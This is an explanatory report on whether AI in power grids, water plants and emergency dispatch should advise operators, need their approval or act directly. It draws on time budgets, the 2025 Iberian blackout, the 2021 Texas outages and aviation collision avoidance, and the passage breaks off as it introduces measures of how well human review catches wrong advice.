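# Advisory AI versus direct AI control of critical infrastructure

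## How infrastructure is run and what an AI may be allowed to do in it

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply electricity, water, emergency response and other services that people cannot easily go without. Companies and public bodies run these systems from control rooms, where staff watch measurements and send commands, and in recent years they have begun to add artificial intelligence. An AI connected to a power grid or a water plant can recommend actions for staff to accept or reject, or it can send commands directly to the equipment. In intermediate arrangements, a person must confirm each command or has a set time to stop it.

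Mistakes in running infrastructure have physical results. A breaker that opens in error can black out a district, and too much chlorine in treated water reaches people's taps. Delay can also cause harm. If a correct recommendation goes unread for twenty minutes, the line may overload before anyone acts on it. Ordinary automation already does much of the fast work in these systems without people or AI, so anyone comparing an AI with human operators also has to compare it with that automation.

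### The layers of control

Most sites are arranged in roughly the same way. Sensors measure the process, controllers near the equipment adjust it, supervisory software collects the data and displays it on screens, and an operator (the person on shift) supervises and may issue commands. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. Part of OT is fixed automation, meaning devices and rules that act on preset conditions and do not learn.

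A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current, which should stay near 60 hertz in North America, falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Sensors on lines and transformers report voltages, currents and breaker positions to the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which also carries commands back. Other programs estimate the state of the whole network and compute what would happen if a given line failed. Using this information, the operator may open a breaker, ask a power plant for more output, or change a setpoint, the target value that a lower-level controller is set to maintain.

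Some power grid controls act without anyone approving the action at the time. A protection relay measures the current on a line and trips the breaker within a fraction of a second when the reading looks like a short circuit. Governors on generators admit more steam or water as the frequency falls. A central program, automatic generation control, sends corrections to selected plants every few seconds. If the frequency keeps dropping, other relays disconnect blocks of customers. Engineers chose the conditions for these actions months or years earlier, and the operator learns of each action afterwards.

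A water treatment plant is slower. It takes water from a river or reservoir, adds a coagulant that makes the dirt clump together and settle, then filters the water and adds chlorine. Instruments measure flow, cloudiness, acidity and remaining chlorine. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run each step. For example, the operator enters a chlorine setpoint of 1.0 milligram per litre, and the controller speeds up or slows down the dosing pump to hold it. The fixed automation is mostly interlocks, which are simple rules such as stopping the dosing pump when the water stops flowing. A bad setpoint may take hours to reach customers, which leaves time to catch it if something looks wrong.

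In an ambulance dispatch centre, a call-taker asks scripted questions and records the call's priority. A dispatcher then assigns a vehicle, using computer-aided dispatch software that shows where the ambulances are and proposes a suitable one nearby. Fixed rules route calls to free call-takers, and some services let the software send the first vehicle without waiting for the dispatcher. Dispatch differs from the other sites because people carry out the final instruction. Unlike a valve, an ambulance crew can radio back that the address makes no sense.

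How much harm an AI can do in such a system depends largely on the layer at which it joins. An AI that writes chlorine setpoints still has the logic controller and interlocks beneath it as safeguards, but there may be none beneath an AI that replaces a protection relay. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, counts autonomous protection among the high-consequence actions for which it suggests hybrid designs, with a fallback and manual conditions.

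### Four modes and one test

A single question sorts the possible arrangements: what happens if the person does nothing?

| Mode | If the operator does nothing | To get the opposite result, the operator must |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Nothing changes, and no command exists | Carry out the action by hand |
| Approval | A prepared command stays unsent | Confirm it |
| Veto | The command goes out when the set time ends | Stop it before then |
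| Direct control | The command has already taken effect | Reverse it, if it can be reversed |

An AI at the water plant might calculate that chlorine will fade faster in a warm afternoon and that the setpoint should rise from 1.0 to 1.2. In advisory mode, the AI sends a message and the operator types in the new value. In approval mode, the value is already filled in and the operator clicks to accept it. In veto mode, the change takes effect in ten minutes unless the operator cancels it, and under direct control the AI makes the change immediately. If the operator is across the site dealing with a broken pump, the setpoint stays at 1.0 in the first two modes and becomes 1.2 in the last two. The plant therefore misses a useful correction in advisory and approval modes if the AI is right, and doses the water wrongly in veto mode and under direct control if the AI is relying on a fouled sensor.

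Advisory and approval mode have the same result on the test, but they are worth separating because they require different amounts of effort from the operator. In advisory mode, an operator who has to enter a value or find the right breaker on the diagram goes over the decision a second time. In approval mode, a confirm button removes that step, which saves time when time is short but also makes it easy to agree without reading.

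The modes describe functions, so one product can operate in several modes at once. It may control voltage directly, need approval before switching a line, and only advise on which customers to disconnect in an emergency. It is therefore usually more useful to ask a vendor for a list of functions, with the test answered for each, than to ask whether the system is advisory.

### Levels, stages and the operator's final say

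Engineers have been making such lists for almost fifty years. The best-known is a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. At level one the computer gives no help. At level two it offers a full set of options, at three a short list, and at four a single suggestion. At level five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven upwards it acts by itself. It always reports its actions to the person at seven, only on request at eight, only when it selects them for reporting at nine, and never at ten.

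The four modes fit fairly easily onto this scale. Advisory mode covers levels two to four, approval is level five, veto is level six and direct control is everything above. The older scale divides direct control more finely, which matters because two AIs with direct control can differ a great deal if one reports every action and the other reports only what it classes as important.

A single scale doesn't describe systems well when they do several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A storm-response tool might gather all the sensor data automatically, do most of the analysis, suggest two or three repairs and execute none of them. This tool is only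 at level three on the 1978 scale, but in the four-stage model its first two stages are nearly fully automated. The operator depends heavily on those stages because they determine what information the operator sees.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do instead of merely taking over part of it. Researchers dispute how well such models predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed with Kaber that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what happens in real control rooms. The scales are safest as a vocabulary for describing who may do what, and are a poor substitute for observing operators as they use a system.

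For the North American grid, the most relevant scheme comes from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability standards that grid companies must follow. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations uses three modes, but the number of modes matters less than NERC's condition that the operator have the final say. Advisory and approval modes clearly meet this condition. Veto mode meets it only if the operator can read and judge the command before the time runs out. Direct control is hard to reconcile with it because the operator has a say only after the command has been carried out.

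### Where the label misleads

A label such as "decision support" usually describes what a screen shows. To apply the test, someone has to trace the AI's output from the screen, or from the file or database that receives it, to the equipment. Under this test, several common designs fall into a different category than their names suggest.

**Advice that operators always accept.** Suppose an AI proposes a new voltage setpoint every five minutes, or 144 times in a twelve-hour shift. Spending twenty seconds on each proposal would take 48 minutes of the operator's time, and a real check, such as comparing neighbouring voltages or confirming that a sensor works, takes longer. If the operator accepts all 144, the AI is setting the voltage, even though the operator enters each change. The formal answer to the test is still that nothing happens if the operator does nothing, but in practice the operator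 always acts on the proposal. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that the AI is in control, since operators should accept good advice. It also matters whether they catch the wrong proposals. Stewart and colleagues describe the risk as automation dependency, in which people make fewer manual checks and failures stay hidden until they become critical.

**A forecast that feeds automatic dispatch.** Many grid operators run a program that uses a demand forecast, among other inputs, to compute every few minutes how much each power plant should produce, and then sends the plants their targets. If a learned model supplies that forecast, it will be documented as a forecasting tool with no authority over anything. But if its forecast is 300 megawatts too low on a hot afternoon, the program orders 300 megawatts too little, the plants follow their targets, and frequency sags until automatic generation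 control and the reserves make up the difference. No operator approved the forecast or had occasion to reject it. This is direct control, even though it passes through another program, and it extends as far as a bad forecast can change the dispatch. For this reason, Stewart and colleagues list forecast errors among the operational risks, with imbalances and failed reserve margins as the result. They also describe neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation of the best allowable pattern of generation, quickly enough for dispatch decisions in near real time. In that case the learned model does the program's central calculation instead of supplying one of its inputs.

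**An AI that selects which alarms appear.** A large disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms in minutes, and software that hides the repetitive ones helps operators. It can also influence what they do, although it is usually considered to have no control because it sends no commands. If it hides an important alarm, the operator won't see it and so won't act on it. In the four-stage model, this is heavy automation of the first two stages, at roughly level nine. Similarly, an AI that ranks waiting emergency calls doesn't dispatch ambulances, but its ranking affects how long callers wait. For such systems, the test needs a second question about whether the full list still reaches anyone if the operator does nothing.

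Utilities in fire-prone regions such as California use models to detect abnormal conditions near power lines from temperature and smoke sensor data. According to Stewart and colleagues, a high-risk flag can trigger corrective actions, including cutting power to the line or changing its protection settings. They classify this use as detection, but where the trigger is automatic, the model's output determines whether the homes on that line have electricity.

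The term "direct control" can also make an AI sound more influential than it is. An AI that directly controls one battery, within narrow limits and with a fixed controller below it, probably has less influence on the grid than an "advisory" demand forecast that feeds automatic dispatch. Legal categories, such as whether a system counts as a safety component, do not necessarily match any of the modes.

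### What is in use in late 2026

Published accounts from the past two years deal mostly with electricity, and most of the systems they describe predict or recommend. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reported in October that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. Outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit are holding back wider use. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. TenneT, the Dutch-German grid operator, built GridOptions, a tool that proposes switching actions to its operators.

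Texas gives a fair picture of how far a large grid operator has gone in using AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, with roughly 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) names two tools in current use. One forecasts the charge held in grid batteries and the demand of large, flexible customers, and the other flags anomalies in market prices. The report lists real-time recommendations for control-room operators as a possible use of machine learning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported on December 3 that ERCOT and MIT are working together on machine learning for interconnection studies, which determine whether and how a new plant or data centre can join the grid. An error in these planning studies can be expensive, but it doesn't immediately trip breakers. The US Energy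 Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools closer to the control room, which would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July. This funding shows intent but is little evidence of what is already in use.

Systems that send commands are rarer and harder to identify. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the industry still approached fully autonomous grid optimisation cautiously, but they cited Entergy Louisiana as a success. The utility uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failing. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes by rerouting power and isolating problems automatically. This account combines advice, which is predicting a failure so that a crew can replace the transformer, with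 commands to reroute power, which utilities can also automate with fixed switching rules. The totals don't show how many outages were prevented by the learned model, how many by the switching, and how many by crews with a better list of transformers to replace.

The clearest 2026 example of an AI that acts without waiting for human approval comes from industrial sites. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026), the head of the Chinese company Envision describes factories and industrial parks as autonomous energy managers, which continuously balance their own solar panels, batteries and purchases from the grid. Envision is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible, partly because the park's owner bears most of the consequences of a bad decision and the public grid outside has its own protection. In the distribution network,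 the meter maker Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the meter. Potential uses include voltage optimisation and fault detection. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which sells plant control systems, says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data.

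Judging by their descriptions, the forecasting and control systems above are all narrow learned models that take in numbers and output numbers. Language models, by contrast, take in free text and can produce nearly anything. The California grid operator, CAISO, is piloting one called Genie for outage management. Operators otherwise sift by hand through large volumes of data and free-form outage reports to judge how outages affect the grid. Dairyland Power Cooperative sells a private generative AI service, VoltWrite, to other rural cooperatives, and one use connects it to field inspectors' augmented-reality glasses. As described, neither system operates equipment. But Genie raises the alarm problem in a new form, because an operator who reads a summary of forty outage reports may not open every report.

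A language-model agent goes further and carries out a series of steps with software tools, choosing each step as it goes. Stewart and colleagues say that utilities are beginning to bring agents into operational workflows, but the deployments they name are assistants. ERCOT sees language models as supportive tools under expert oversight because they have little training data from the field, no safety guardrails and poor grounding in physics, and their outputs vary by chance. The models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the concerns about their ability are probably out of date, but the problem of checking their answers has changed less. RTO Insider, a trade publication, quoted a specialist named Yuzifovich, who said that tools that answer from a utility's own documents are right most of the time, but "you don't know when" they are wrong. The tools save no time if users therefore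 have to verify every answer.

Auditing is a problem for every kind of system in this survey. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would also struggle to apply the do-nothing test to its own history, because it couldn't tell whether a change came from the AI, an operator who agreed with it, or an operator who never looked.

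### Who wants more autonomy, and who wants people in charge

The argument for autonomy comes mainly from vendors, consultants and associated organisations, and it rests on speed and complexity. In the World Economic Forum article, Divya Reddy of the Forum and Kenneth Cheng of the consultancy Accenture write that human operators work in minutes, while AI can detect anomalies, reroute flows and coordinate storage in milliseconds. GE Vernova's *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* promotes the company's grid software by arguing that weather, variable supply and scattered small generators have "overwhelmed traditional grid management practices".

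Relays already do the work that must happen in milliseconds, so an AI would have to outperform relays rather than people, which makes the millisecond comparison weaker than it sounds. The complexity argument is better because coordinating many voltage regulators and inverters, or hundreds of batteries, involves too many decisions for an operator and too many combinations for a table of preset rules. Stewart and colleagues, who have no product to sell, add that going without AI also carries risks, because manual work becomes a bottleneck in emergencies and overloaded operators misread complicated situations.

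The other side consists mostly of organizations that answer for blackouts or study them. NERC wants the operator to have the final say, and cybersecurity agencies in several countries also insist on human oversight in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology. A working group at CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, studied the question from early 2022 to mid-2024 and warned that less oversight can leave operators understanding less about how AI-driven outcomes affect the network. Utility Dive reports that New York's auditors saw risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. Stewart and colleagues also favor human control of dangerous functions. They would keep people in the loop or in approval roles where the impact is high and allow more autonomy where it is low. Their low-impact example is an AI that writes outage texts to customers, and their high-impact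 example is an AI that controls a transmission breaker.

The same study comes closest to comparing the two risks. The Idaho team rated the consequences of an AI going wrong, through attack or corrupted data, and separately the consequences of not having the AI. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and they caution that real severity depends heavily on the installation. Autonomous grid control got the worst rating for an AI going wrong, but only a moderate one for not having the AI. Fault detection, which an AI can do in advisory mode, got the high rating for not having the AI, because going without it may mean larger outages, slower restoration and hazards that people find too late.

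## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

Whether a function can wait for a person depends largely on how long it takes for harm to occur and how long a person needs to respond. It makes sense to compare these times before debating how good the AI is. Advisory and approval modes are not viable if harm occurs within half a second, but speed is a weak reason to remove the operator if it takes six hours.

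### Drawing up a time budget

A time budget adds up the time each step takes between the start of a problem and an effective correction, and compares the total with the time before harm. Most cases have six steps. Sensors register the change, and software computes an estimate or a recommendation. The operator then has to notice the problem, diagnose its cause and decide on a response. Finally, the equipment has to execute the command. A gas-fired plant, for example, may need several minutes to change its output.

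Suppose a power line has taken on the load of a neighbouring line that has failed, and will trip in 20 minutes unless a power plant elsewhere changes its output. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Existing tools | AI in approval mode | AI under direct control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Computing | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 1 minute | Up to 1 minute |
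| Noticing | 1 minute | 1 minute | None |
| Diagnosing | 5 minutes | 2 minutes, to check the AI's diagnosis | None |
| Deciding | 2 minutes | 1 minute | None |
| Executing | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | About 18 minutes | About 10 minutes | About 6 minutes |

In the computing step, programs work out what would happen after a further failure. They typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes, according to the Electric Power Research Institute's technical note *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). With a five-minute cycle, the operator in the example beats the deadline by two minutes, but with a ten-minute cycle the operator can miss it by three. Running the same program every minute would save four minutes without giving an AI any authority. Approval mode leaves ten minutes to spare, so the extra four minutes that direct control saves matter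 little here. If the line were going to trip in eight minutes, only direct control would act in time.

Time budgets like this tend to be too optimistic because people fill in typical times rather than the time a slow response takes on a bad night, when other alarms are on the screen and several recommendations may already be waiting for approval. The deadline is also the last moment when the correction still works, which may be well before the harm occurs. For example, lowering the chlorine setpoint doesn't protect people downstream from overdosed water that has already left the treatment plant.

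### How much time the equipment allows

European law contains some of the shortest deadlines. Regulation 2016/631 requires generators to stay connected during a short circuit for a set time, generally between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, which is in effect the time relays and breakers have to clear the fault. Regulation 2017/1485 requires plants that hold frequency reserves in continental Europe to deliver them in full within 30 seconds. The US Surface Water Treatment Rule does not allow chlorine in water entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours.

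Recent incidents fall in the middle of the range. *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a broken wire that tripped a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and the remaining lines began to overload. One of them disconnected, and the area split off from the rest of the grid and immediately collapsed. The other European timing comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

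| Event | Time available | What normally acts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short circuit on a transmission line | 0.14 to 0.25 seconds | Relay and breaker | EU Regulation 2016/631 |
| Chain of overvoltage trips, Spain | 22 seconds from the first large trip to loss of step with Europe | Voltage control at power plants | ENTSO-E |
| Sudden loss of a large power plant | 30 seconds | Governors and batteries that hold reserves | EU Regulation 2017/1485 |
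| Frequency at or below 59.4 hertz, Texas | 9 minutes before generators may disconnect | Operators, with relays below 59.3 hertz | ERCOT |
| Line overloads after a failure, Czech Republic | Minutes | Operators | ENTSO-E |
| Too little chlorine leaving a water plant | 4 hours | Operator and dosing controller | US Surface Water Treatment Rule |

These times include legal limits, which regulators usually set with some margin, and timings from single incidents, which could have been shorter or longer on another day. Still, the longest is more than 50,000 times the shortest, so saying that grid or water operators are "too slow" means very little without naming the function. Nobody can complete the six steps in the times given in the first three rows. The rows measured in minutes are harder to judge, and there it matters how fast people can work out what is wrong.

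### How quickly people diagnose a fault

The best-known figures come from nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted a method for estimating human error in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final edition of 1983 contains a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a control-room crew has not yet correctly diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after the alarm.

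| Minutes after the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Certain | None given |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to certain |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 330 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 million to 1 in 3,300 |

If a second abnormal event closely follows the first, the handbook adds about ten minutes to the times on its curve. By these figures, more than a tenth of crews would need longer than the five minutes available for diagnosis in the overloaded-line example.

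The table looks more precise than it is. Swain and Guttmann based the curve largely on expert judgement rather than timed trials, and the uncertainty ranges cover a factor of 100 or more. They had in mind a nuclear crew of several trained people responding to a clear alarm, which is not much like one dispatcher working alone at night. The curve also leaves out the time needed to act after the diagnosis. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since written that many conventional methods of this type lacked a strong data basis, and that the uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect its decisions.

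The rough shape of the curve holds despite these objections. A crew that has one minute to diagnose an unfamiliar fault will almost certainly fail, and one that has half an hour will usually succeed. Between about five and twenty minutes, the curve can't establish whether a crew has enough time, and an owner would do better to time its own operators in a simulator. The handbook has no values for crews who receive a diagnosis from an AI. Such a diagnosis might shorten the work a great deal, or it might lead operators to settle on a wrong explanation.

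### Why late corrections have to be weak

Voltage, frequency and chlorine levels need continual correction rather than a single timely action, and a delay does damage even if each correction eventually arrives. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, a person turns up the hot tap, feels that the water is still cold, and turns it up again. The hot water from both turns then arrives together, making the shower too hot.

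In the simplest model, *x* is the distance from the target, and the controller pushes it back at a rate proportional to the error it measured a time τ ago:

dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)

Here K is the strength of the correction. If K is too large for the delay, the controller is still pushing after the error has gone, and each overshoot is bigger than the last. The limit between swings that die out and swings that grow is a steady wave, x = cos(ωt), where ω is how fast it oscillates. Putting the wave into the equation gives

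ω · sin(ωt) = K · cos(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides match at every moment only if ω equals K and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2. The loop is therefore stable only if Kτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57).

K must stay below 0.79 per second with a delay of 2 seconds, which an automatic controller could achieve. With a delay of 5 minutes, which is quick for a person who has to notice, check and approve, K must stay below 0.0052 per second, so the correction has to be 150 times weaker. At that limit, the five-minute loop would swing up and down every 20 minutes without settling.

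Engineers keep K well below the limit. To bring the error back without overshoot, Kτ must be at most 1/e, about 0.37, so K can be at most 11 per minute with the short delay and 0.074 per minute with the long one. If a disturbance raises *x* at a constant rate *d*, the error grows until it reaches d/K, where the correction balances the disturbance, so a smaller K leaves a larger error. Suppose rising solar output pushes the voltage on a 400-kilovolt grid up by 1 kilovolt per minute. At these values of K, the voltage settles about 0.09 kilovolts too high with the short delay and 13.6 kilovolts too high with the long one, which is two-thirds of the way to the usual European limit of 420.

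Many real controllers also act on the accumulated error, which eventually removes the standing offset, and a good operator anticipates the midday solar peak instead of waiting for it. The delay τ includes the time taken by sensing, computing, the person and the equipment's response. Removing the approval step therefore shortens the delay but does not eliminate it, and an AI that corrects too strongly given the remaining delay will also produce swings.

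### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is the best recent example of a grid failing faster than its operators could respond. ENTSO-E's 49-member expert panel published its final report on 20 March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account.

The problem was high voltage. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Power plants can absorb it and adjust the amount continuously. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb a fixed amount once connected, and Spain's operators switched them by hand.

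| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swings crossed the grid. Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to climb at many points. Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
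| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected |

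Most of the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. The times are the panel's best reconstruction. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's warnings that owners had no fault records for some of the early trips and that poorly synchronised clocks make the exact order uncertain.

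ENTSO-E told journalists that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest only minutes earlier, because voltage had dropped during the swings. From 12:32, they had 57 seconds before the Granada transformer tripped and another 22 before the country's grid lost synchronism. Even on a generous reading of the diagnosis curve, that was far too little time to identify the problem, and switching the reactors took further processing time.

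The operators had more time than that if we count from an earlier point. Ten minutes passed between the end of the second swing and the final rise. EPRI goes further back, to about 10:30, when overvoltage had already disconnected some large customers. The operators did not then move the grid to a more cautious state, for example by starting hydroelectric units that control voltage. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours, and disconnected others and reconnected them within ten minutes. Late corrections produce this sort of pattern, although solar output and exports were also moving the voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, so its emphasis on the control room is not neutral.

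The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued instead that its reactors had worked correctly, and that such fixed devices cannot replace the continuous control that power plants were supposed to provide. In its reply to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) cited simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout does not happen when certain conventional plants absorb more reactive power. Both positions can be true. The simulations suggest that more absorption would have prevented the blackout, and idle reactors could have provided some of it if they had connected early enough.

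Accounts differ on how strong the panel's recommendation on the reactors was. According to Power Magazine's summary, grid operators should put them under automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation, that operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Either way, the recommendation is voluntary and the technology is old. The French grid operator already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

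This remedy does not require a learned model, but the blackout also exposed problems with fixed automation. Relays carried out the chain of trips, and some plants had set theirs to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules permitted. The automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers tends to raise a voltage that is already high.

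### Texas, February 2021

People did act in time in Texas four years earlier. Extreme cold had shut down power plants across the state, and in the early hours of 15 February the grid's frequency began to fall. ERCOT's rules allow generators to disconnect once the frequency has been at or below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes, and their disconnection would probably have brought down the grid. According to ERCOT, the frequency stayed below that level for four minutes and 23 seconds. Operators ordered utilities to disconnect customers in several large steps, and the frequency recovered.

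The lowest frequency was 59.3 hertz, according to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation for NERC. Automatic relays in Texas begin to disconnect customers at exactly that level. If the frequency had stayed at 59.35 hertz, none of these relays would have acted, but the generators would still have disconnected automatically after nine minutes, so operators had to intervene in that range themselves.

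They could do it in minutes because they had very little to diagnose. Forecasts had warned of the cold for days, and plants were visibly failing. When no more generation is available, the one obvious remedy for falling frequency is to shed load, and utilities already had plans for that. The Spanish operators had less than a minute and a half, but they also faced an unfamiliar problem with several possible responses.

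The operators saved the grid, but at the peak they had 20,000 megawatts of demand disconnected. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and that at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected with the outages. Some of the disconnections cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power plants, which made the shortage worse, and utilities had difficulty rotating the cuts among customers. The operators were right to shed load, and they decided quickly. Choosing whom to disconnect was harder, and a frequency reading contains no information about that.

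### When advice in the cockpit became automatic

Over several decades, aviation has moved collision avoidance, which must happen in well under a minute, from advice to automatic action. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before their closest approach. Its designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds.

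On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later their onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The German accident investigators wrote in their 2004 report that procedures had left unclear which instruction took priority.

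Each crew had received advice it could act on in time, but the Russian crew could not resolve the contradiction between TCAS and the controller in half a minute. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. International rules later made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when the controller contradicts it. TCAS was still advisory in form, but crews had little left to decide. In 2009 European regulators certified an Airbus function in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot disconnects it. This is direct control, because the aircraft climbs or descends even if the crew does nothing.

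The case supports automatic action when time is short and hesitation is dangerous, but it is weaker support for AI. TCAS follows fixed rules, chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres, and coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two do not pick the same direction. Engineers also had many years of recorded encounters before they let the autopilot follow its instructions. A grid-wide controller has far more possible actions, and the plants and customers it affects do not all run compatible software.

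### Which tasks need both speed and judgement

If people are too slow, an owner can use an AI, but can also install a relay, run existing programs more often, keep more reserve, or decide in advance what operators will do. For an individual shunt reactor, a rule such as "connect if the voltage stays above 420 kilovolts for two seconds" meets the deadline, and engineers can test it completely. EPRI warns that such schemes need careful design, since badly coordinated devices could switch too often or send the voltage too far the other way. Avoiding these problems requires good engineering, but only sometimes a learned model.

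The case for AI is stronger when the right action depends on the state of the whole system and a person has too little time to work it out. Coordinating reactors, batteries and inverters during a fast voltage rise is probably the best example, because the choice of device to switch depends on what the others are about to do. Relieving several overloads after an unplanned pair of failures, as in the Czech Republic, also depends on the whole system but leaves a few minutes, so it might be enough for the AI to prepare a command for a person to approve. In that incident, automatic load shedding failed too, because the isolated area had far too little generation for its demand, so an AI would have had to act before the area split off.

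Load shedding also takes judgement, but much of it can be done before the emergency. The circuits that supply gas compressors or hospitals change over months, and the amount of rooftop solar power on each circuit changes by the hour. Disconnecting a circuit with many solar panels can remove more generation than demand. Software could update the list of circuits to disconnect every few minutes, with a person checking its rules, and ordinary relays could act on the latest version in an emergency. The list would still determine which circuits are disconnected, just as a forecast that feeds an automatic system affects what that system does, but an operator has hours to inspect the list.

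An AI might have connected the idle reactors in time to prevent the blackout in Spain, but so would an automatic switch triggered by a voltage threshold. Any subtler response would have required data that nobody had. Operators lacked real-time monitoring of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the plants supplied, and local network companies had no production data for generators below one megawatt, as pv magazine reported. The blackout was also the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on past European disturbances would have had no example of it. A faster controller that lacked the same information could have made a wrong decision sooner.

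A system that acts faster can also act again before it sees the effect of its last action. EPRI notes that customers' equipment and local transformers take time to settle after each switching action, and that operators commonly wait between actions to see the effect. An AI can simulate the effect instead of waiting, which is an advantage if its model of the grid is accurate. If the model is inaccurate, the AI may make ten changes before the first measurement shows that something is wrong. This is one reason to limit how much and how often it may act.

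The rule gives the water plant four hours to correct a low chlorine reading, which is usually enough during the day, when an operator is on site. At night a small plant may have nobody on site, and if the next shift starts in eight hours, the deadline will pass before anyone notices the reading. The owner could let an AI change the setpoint, but an alarm that rings the on-call operator's phone would also meet the deadline.

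## Testing whether human review catches wrong advice

An operator with four hours to check a chlorine recommendation still has to recognise when it is wrong. How often people recognised wrong advice varied widely between experiments. Some reviewers accepted most of it, and others rejected good advice, including their own. Owners can't safely apply any published figure to a particular control room, so those who rely on human review have to measure how well it works there.

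### Catch rate and refusal rate

The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that human review stops. The refusal rate, *r*, is the share of correct recommendations that it rejects. Either rate is of little use alone, because an operator can get a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything or a refusal rate of 0% by accepting everything.

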